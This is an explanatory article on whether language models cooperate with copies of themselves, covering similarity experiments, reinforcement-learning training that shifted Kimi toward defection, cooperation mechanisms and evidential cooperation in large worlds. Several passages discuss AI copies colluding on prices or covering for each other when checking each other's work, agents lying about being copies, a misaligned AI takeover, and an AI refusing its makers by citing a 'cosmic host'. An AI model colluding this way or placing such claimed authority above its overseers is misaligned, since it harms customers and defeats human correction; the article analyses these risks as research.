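| Source of the score | Average payoff with the outside formula | Average payoff when models judge for themselves |
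| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questionnaire | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The method made the largest difference in the last row. The models often gave different answers to the hard academic questions, so the outside formula gave them low similarity scores and they nearly always defected. When the models judged similarity themselves, they rated each other as much more similar and cooperated about 62% of the time, although their answers differed just as much. Their explanations seem to have caused much of this, because the ratings fell when the researchers showed each model only the other's answers. Language models tend to explain themselves in similar ways, which may make their decisions seem more alike than they are.

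### Working out the likeness without a score

In practice, agents are seldom given a score for how similar their partner is to them. Meulemans and colleagues studied models that had to infer how alike they were, and reported in August 2026 that models that planned optimally repeatedly settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. Kundu and colleagues found near-total defection when they left out the similarity score, but the models in the two experiments had different information. According to Kundu and colleagues, the models in the Meulemans study could see a history of earlier interactions when they made their final decision, and a history shows how a partner behaves.

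Meulemans and colleagues explain their result with the theory of agents that treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. They think the theory fits language models, which predict their own future actions along with their future observations. An *embedded equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour that is stable given how similar the agents really are. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that agents of this kind end up close to a subjective version of that equilibrium if their starting hypotheses include the truth. In the subjective version, each agent's behaviour is best according to its own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about how similar the agents are.

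The observed cooperation fits this theory, but other explanations are possible. A model can also learn from earlier play whether its partner tends to cooperate, and models may have picked up the habit of returning favours from human writing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to vary how alike the partners are while keeping their record of cooperation the same.

Kundu and colleagues report that in 2026 Za, Panos and Cuheln told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, and found that cooperation depended on this expected shared reasoning and not on whether the other player was the same model. Someone who accepts Soares's view of twins would behave this way, since on that view only the reasoning behind the choice has to match.

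Similarity in how models represent information internally also seems to affect cooperation. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, measured this similarity and had 276 pairs of models play eight games. Pairs with more similar representations cooperated more, even after accounting for differences in ability, but produced less novel and creative work. Their cooperation need not involve acausal reasoning, because similar models may just understand each other and coordinate more easily.

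### Training a model against copies of itself

A model's leanings can also change during training. In 2026 researchers trained Kimi K2.6, one of the models that had cooperated fully at high similarity scores, on prisoner's dilemmas against other instances of itself. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program's attempts are graded and it becomes more likely to repeat those that score well.

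Most of the 32 prompts told a short story, such as one about two stallholders who could each hold or slash their prices. In others, Kimi wrote something harmless, such as a haiku, and the payoff depended on whether its haiku and its copy's mentioned a river. No prompt used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognized the game. The basic payoffs were each 1 point lower than in the running example, so two cooperators got 1 each, two defectors got 0, and a defector who met a cooperator got 2 while the cooperator lost 1.

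Each step of training worked like this:

1. Kimi answers the same prompt 16 times.
2. Each answer receives the average payoff it would get against the other 15.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's average from each grade. Answers above the average become more likely in future, and answers below it become less likely.

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers are to cooperate. Each cooperator then meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, and each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors.

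| Answer | Calculation | Grade | Compared with the group's average of 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 | 0.47 | 0.28 below |
| Defect | (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 | 1.60 | 0.85 above |

Training therefore makes defection more likely, whatever the mixture of answers. In a group of 16, a defector's grade is always 17/15 (about 1.13) points higher than a cooperator's, while the group's average equals the share of answers that cooperate. As defection spreads, the average falls from 0.75 towards 0, although every answer would get 1 if they all cooperated. The procedure only compares answers within a group, so nothing corrects this. If all 16 cooperated, there would be no difference to learn from, but a single defection would be enough to start the decline.

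The grading thus builds in CDT's comparison. It compares how a cooperator and a defector do against nearly the same opponents, and doesn't account for the opponents being copies whose behaviour changes along with the model's. So Kimi's shift towards defection doesn't support the claim that defecting against a copy is rational.

The researchers could have paired up the answers instead. In a group of two cooperators and two defectors, one of the three possible pairings puts the cooperators together, and they then score higher than the defectors. In the other two, each cooperator loses 1 point and each defector gains 2. This method would be less steady, but the researchers expected it to lead to the same result.

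Training converged after 70 steps. In a sample from the first step, Kimi went back and forth on the stallholders' prices, concluded that its copy would do whatever it did, and held its price. In a sample from the last step, it again noted that its copy would reason the same way, but concluded that both would slash their prices, and slashed its own.

### What changed in Kimi's stated views

Although the training rewarded only choices in games, Kimi's opinions about decision theory also changed. The researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before the training. Most of its earlier answers had favored FDT, updateless theory and similar views rather than EDT.

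After the training, 24 of Kimi's answers to DTBench's attitude questions switched from one that only EDT favours to one that only CDT favours, and 2 switched the other way. The net shift to CDT was about 32% of the answers that only EDT had favoured. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 involved a stag hunt, and 3 were abstract. So the effect had spread well beyond the games Kimi practised. Kimi still answered almost 90% of the capability questions correctly, so the training is unlikely to have simply confused it.

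The opinions Kimi expressed after training depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. When they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after training. Its reasoning suggests that mentioning the forum, most of whose users favour cooperating, was enough to make it abandon its new view.

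It is also hard to tell from a model's defection which theory it follows. Two runs of Kimi share a probability of cooperating but make separate random draws, so under EDT one run's choice is evidence about the other's only because it is a sample of that probability. As with Ann, *d* is 1/3 if Kimi thinks every rate of cooperation is equally likely. Under the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, *d* is 1/2 and the two choices are equally good under EDT. If Kimi has measured its own rate precisely, *d* is 0 and under EDT it should defect.

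A model that knew itself very well could therefore defect against its copy without accepting CDT, at least if it judged the single act and not the policy behind it. Some of the prompts also gave 10 points instead of 2 to a defector who met a cooperator. In those games, two copies that each cooperate with probability *p*, using separate random draws, average 9*p* − 8*p*² points. This average peaks at about 2.5 points when *p* is about 56%, compared with 1 point if they always cooperate, so even an updateless agent would defect fairly often.

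The result also has some theoretical support. Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that in certain settings where rewards depend on an agent's policy as well as its act, one common kind of reinforcement learning can settle only on behaviour that CDT would endorse. The theorem covers agents that learn a value for each act and keep trying all of them. It does not cover opinions, and Kimi was trained differently. The experiment therefore adds evidence that what a language model learns in training can also affect what it says about decision theory.

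The researchers generalize cautiously, because they trained only one model and designed the games to make the effect as easy as possible to observe. They think it very unlikely that a company would train its models on games so similar to the twin prisoner's dilemma. More ordinary training with several agents may push models towards CDT much more weakly and less consistently, but there may also be far more of such training. A company might also easily override the effect by training for the attitudes it wants. So far, stronger models have been less sympathetic to CDT, so any such pressure has not yet reversed the overall trend. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in a company's normal training, and they are unsure how best to prevent it.

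## What would this mean for cooperation among AI systems?

People copy software all the time, so an AI system is more likely than a person to face an exact copy of itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that copies or near-copies of the same agent may act for different people. If Ann and Ben both let the same company's model negotiate for them, each side faces something close to the twin prisoner's dilemma.

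### Why AI systems fit the theory better than people do

Two instances of one model run on the same *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to an input. Models from different companies are less alike, but they learn from much of the same text and share many design features.

Anyone who has two models' files can check whether the models are identical without understanding either one. Readable code can also help agents that differ to cooperate. In one of Conitzer and Oesterheld's examples, two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to give. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If each fund cleans its own streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to climate work instead, each gets 40,000. Per dollar, this is Ann and Ben's game, since a fund that switches to climate work loses 1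 unit and the other gains 2.

If AI systems manage the funds and donors insist on open-source software, each system can read the other's code and make its gift depend on what the other will do. Cooperating only with exact copies wouldn't work here, because each system may contain code specific to its fund's causes.

An AI system may also be unsure whether it is the original or a simulation. Suppose one player can give $10 to a second player, who receives triple that amount, $30, and can then return some of it. Ordinarily the second player has no reason to return anything, so the first gives nothing. Now suppose the first player can simulate the second beforehand and gives the money only if the simulation returns $12.

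A second player that has just received $30 might be that simulation. If it is, returning $12 causes the real second player to receive $30, which then keeps $18 if it acts the same way. If it is the real player, returning the money costs it $12. Even under CDT, a player that cares what happens to the real player should therefore return the money if the chance of being the simulation is above 40%.

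### What weakens the link

Two instances of a model with the same weights won't necessarily make the same choices. One may have a search tool, a month of past dealings to draw on and a user who wants to win by any means, while the other has only a short prompt. Most models also generate text partly at random, so even two instances with the same prompt may act differently.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often similar models make the same choice without exchanging messages. They asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer, while others were promised a reward for matching another subject's answer, or for differing from it. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

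| | Two people | Two copies of a model | Average over pairs of models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models were finding a Schelling point, not simply repeating their favourite answers. They chose 1 only 5.8% of the time when any positive number would do, but 78.8% of the time when matching brought a reward. They also found the Schelling point much more reliably than people did.

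This is very different from cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, however. When both players want to match, neither gains by naming a different city, so CDT and EDT recommend the same choice. The agreement rates therefore don't show whether a model treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's. Telling models that they faced an identical copy changed what they wrote about the other player, but changed the agreement rates by only about 2 percentage points.

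Similarity is a disadvantage when copies need to do different things. Copies of one model, Gemma 3 27B, gave the same answer 93% of the time, even when they were rewarded for giving different ones. Hofstadter's twenty telegram senders had the same problem, and the solution is again to randomize. The models did this better when Ballestero and colleagues had them list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, after which two copies agreed only 12% of the time.

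Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also helped copies differ but made them worse at matching. So a company can't use this setting to improve both abilities.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different providers and generations play competitive games similarly but differ in how they cooperate. Models from different companies may therefore be least alike in the behavior that matters most for acausal cooperation.

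### Likeness compared with contracts and other arrangements

The hope is that agents working for different people could avoid mutual defection without negotiating or having met before. Conitzer and Oesterheld show why good intentions may not be enough with an example in which two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent's score is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if they tie.

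If both agents choose 7, each scores 9. An agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 scores 10, so each has a reason to undercut the other, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose 0. The users then get the worst possible service, even though the agents want nearly what their users want. Similarity between the agents could prevent this. If an agent that drops to 6 expects its partner to drop too with probability *b*, its expected score is 10 − 2*b*, which is no better than 9 when *b* is at least 1/2.

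*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four more familiar ways to stop agents from undercutting each other. It tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma from the running example. Each model had instructions to maximize its own points. Without any of these methods, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

- Under *repetition*, the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time. They can see what happened in the last three rounds.
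- Under *reputation*, players change partners every round and can see a new partner's recent record. In a fuller version they can also see the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.
- Under *mediation*, a player can let a third party choose for it, following a plan that everyone can read. The plan might be to cooperate if both players delegate and otherwise to defect for whoever did. Delegating then brings each player 2 points if the other delegates, and refusing brings at most 1.
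- Under a *contract*, players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a defector has to pay a cooperator 2 points, then cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a plan, the models voted, and each then decided whether to use the winner.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens when models that score well become more common, as they might if users switched to them.

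| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of the four arrangements can sustain full cooperation among selfish players. Those that depend on further rounds need a high enough chance of them, and reputation also needs the fuller records. Universal defection remains stable too. The large differences therefore come from how well the models used each arrangement. In a later essay, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediation make the right choice easy to see, while reputation requires a model to interpret a history and guess what it predicts. Under reputation, models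 cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Tewolde warns that the study tested only one or two versions of each arrangement, so better designs might change the ranking.

This comparison didn't include similarity scores. Kundu and colleagues gave their models measured similarity scores, and the results ranged from 0.02 to 0.73 on the same scale, depending on which test produced the score. They used different models and only the prisoner's dilemma, so this is a rough guide, but similarity looks much less dependable than a contract.

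Contracts also work between agents that follow CDT, and between agents that are nothing alike. But a contract needs someone to enforce it, and a mediator needs the players' trust. Acausal reasoning would therefore matter most among agents that have no such third party, no way to talk and no prospect of meeting again.

Average scores can also hide how unevenly the gains from cooperation are shared. Under contracts, the version of Gemini 3 Flash that answered without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. People whose agents cooperate too readily may lose out to the benefit of other people's agents.

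### Harm to people outside the game

The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma cover only the players, so cooperation between them can harm other people. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on games in which two stallholders who both held their prices counted as cooperating, though their customers would consider this price-fixing. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that we generally want firms to compete on price, and that collusion between pricing algorithms is already a concern.

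Collusion that arises because AI systems are alike could be particularly hard to police. Two shops that use the same model might both keep prices high without exchanging a message, so an investigator would find no agreement between them. Ballestero and colleagues quote an official at the US Department of Justice as saying that companies need to ask whether their AI tools help them coordinate with competitors. Copies of a model might also side with one another when people assign them to check each other's work.

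Similar agents can do damage without colluding, because they make the same mistakes. In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms each have jobs for a quarter of the applicants. Each firm's AI agent can concentrate on CVs or on letters, which are equally informative but misleading in different ways. If one agent concentrates on CVs and the other on letters, 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive, compared with 69% if both concentrate on the same thing. Each agent judges equally well in both cases, but when both concentrate on CVs, a good applicant with a poor CV doesn't get a second chance.

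Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2023 that AI could make financial markets more fragile if many traders acted on the same signal from one underlying model. Copies that reason about each other would have a further weakness, because a threat or misleading argument that worked on one would probably work on the others.

An agent can also lie about being a copy. Suppose Ann's agent meets others that all claim to be exact copies of it. Under EDT, cooperating gains it 1 point against a real copy and loses it 1 point against an impostor that always defects, so it should cooperate only if more than half of the claims are true. The share of true claims may fall once other agents learn that they can gain by claiming to be copies.

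Current models would be easy to fool, since some cooperated even when their similarity scores came from random die rolls. A company could confirm which agents run on its model, but those agents would then also know whom they could collude with. Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for every such arrangement, listing its requirements, its guarantees and any failures in tests.

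### Distant AI systems as partners

The agents discussed so far have all been on Earth. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to help distant agents because similar agents are then more likely to help us. Some of these partners might be AI systems. In his 2023 post *Implications of ECL*, Lukas Finnveden considers *misaligned* ones, whose values are very different from what their makers intended. He describes the subject as speculative and isn't confident in any particular claim.

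The partners would have to be distant systems built by other civilizations. A system we build ourselves will know how we treated it before it chooses, so under evidential decision theory its choice can't be evidence about ours.

Finnveden thinks human choices are probably weaker evidence about distant AI systems than about evolved aliens, since an AI system's mind and the decisions it faces are likely to be less like ours. He is unsure how strong the link is even between people. He guesses that, among people who accept ECL, one person's decision is at least 10% as much evidence about the decisions of those with different values as about the decisions of those who share their values. If the two groups are equally large and the figure is exactly 10%, a person should help the other group only when they can do more than ten times as much for its goals as for their own. The figure for AI systems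 would presumably be lower.

Others are more doubtful. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly linked much more closely to those who share their values than to those who don't. He thinks this gives humans and early AI systems, and probably advanced ones too, a reason not to base their actions on ECL. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* argues that such links are more fragile than supporters assume. If so, the agents whose choices are linked to ours would either roughly share our values, which leaves little to trade, or have values we can't predict.

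Supporters can still cite Gloor's point that what an agent wants need not affect how it reasons, but an AI system's training may affect how it responds to the argument for ECL. Kimi's views on decision theory changed after it practised some simple games, and we know nothing about how other civilizations train their systems.

If the links are strong enough, people could benefit distant AI systems in two ways, according to Finnveden. The first is to worry slightly less about a misaligned system taking control of Earth, since it might pursue values that distant systems share. He considers this a minor point. He would be surprised if ECL justified giving a random AI system's values more than half the weight of our own, so preventing a takeover would still be at least half as valuable as before. The argument also applies only if the system that takes over accepts ECL and cares about what happens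 across the universe, and it may do neither.

The second is to build AI so that, if it turns out misaligned, it is more likely to pursue something distant AI systems would approve of. Finnveden finds it very difficult to tell which changes would help and which would harm.

Finnveden is more hopeful about influencing how AI systems treat other civilizations. Even a misaligned system might look for deals that benefit both sides and avoid conflict. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, he asks when we should prefer a benefit of 1 unit to a random distant civilization over some smaller benefit to our own values. His best guess is that ECL makes such work between 1.5 and 10 times as valuable. The estimate relies on his intuition that we would care a little about aliens' values even without ECL.

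A misaligned system that accepted ECL might also treat humans better. Finnveden imagines it leaving humanity a utopia the size of the solar system instead of killing everyone, because this would take few of its resources and would please agents elsewhere. But some of those agents would need to care specifically about preserving civilizations like ours, and to value this above other uses of the same resources.

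### Bostrom's cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested what he called the "Hail Mary" approach, for people who can't give an AI system the full range of human values. They would instead give it the goal of following the lead of hypothetical AI systems elsewhere in the multiverse. If some of those systems had values close enough to ours, the result might be acceptable, or at least better than a botched attempt to specify human values directly.

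Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) discusses what we might owe to a "cosmic host", meaning whatever agent or group of agents has the most influence at the largest scale. Examples include advanced AI systems elsewhere, the operators of a simulation that we live in, or a god. The host's preferences and agreements might amount to norms. Bostrom argues that we may then have moral and prudential reasons to create a superintelligence that respects those norms, and that insisting on human norms at all costs could be arrogant.

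This is close to Critch's view that civilizations could work out shared norms by reasoning, and the same doubts apply. A host that never contacts us also can't correct us if we guess its wishes wrongly, so people could attribute almost any wish to it. The belief could also be dangerous in practice, because an AI system that thought it answered to a higher authority than its makers could cite that authority whenever it refused an instruction, and nobody could check the claim.

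Bostrom's call for modesty is easier to accept than any specific norm. People who think a host may exist could avoid permanently locking in human values and leave the question to successors who understand it better.

### Should people choose an AI system's decision theory?

Companies affect how their models make decisions even when they don't intend to, which is one reason to do it deliberately. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms tend to settle on mutual defection even in games that have a better equilibrium. They call for research on agents that can learn to cooperate with near-copies in complicated, asymmetric situations, because the philosophical literature offers little help on how to build an agent that follows EDT.

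Waiting may also be dangerous. Finnveden worries that people could make unwise commitments in a commitment race, or learn too much too early. He thinks careful work might reduce these risks. He also thinks knowing about ECL might discourage hasty commitments, because they tend to be uncooperative.

The strongest reason for restraint is that nobody knows which decision theory to choose. Finnveden points out that under every formal decision theory we have, an agent can be worse off for having learned something. Different kinds of acausal cooperation may also require different abilities. The LessWrong post *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* tentatively suggests that learning a lot about one's partner is good for acausal trade based on prediction but bad for ECL. So if a company made its model better at predicting other agents, the model might get better at that kind of trade but worse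 at ECL.

The parts of an agent's reasoning also have to fit together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent's opponent simulates it once before the real game, and otherwise there is no simulation. When the agent is about to act, how likely is it that there is no simulation? Some philosophers say 1/2. Others say 1/3, because the agent faces the choice twice if there is a simulation and only once if there isn't. (This is a version of a puzzle called the Sleeping Beauty problem.)

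According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, agents that answer 1/3 will, roughly speaking, make good decisions if they follow CDT, and agents that answer 1/2 will if they follow EDT. An agent that answers 1/3 and follows EDT counts the second instance twice, once in its beliefs and once in its decision. Training a model to accept EDT without changing how it answers such questions could therefore make its decisions worse.

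Finnveden suggests that early AI systems should perhaps not consider questions about acausal influence and cooperation until both they and people can handle them well. This was easier to imagine in 2023 than now, when leading models know the subject thoroughly. A company could still avoid training a model to *act* on acausal arguments, particularly when the model sets prices or checks another model's work, where cooperation between copies would be harmful.

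For agents that meet on Earth, changing the setting may be better than changing the agents. Tewolde stresses that whoever runs a platform may have no control over the goals of the agents that use it, but can still offer them contracts or a mediator. Contracts and mediators work whichever decision theory is correct. A regulator can also read a contract between two pricing agents more easily than it can establish that they reason alike.
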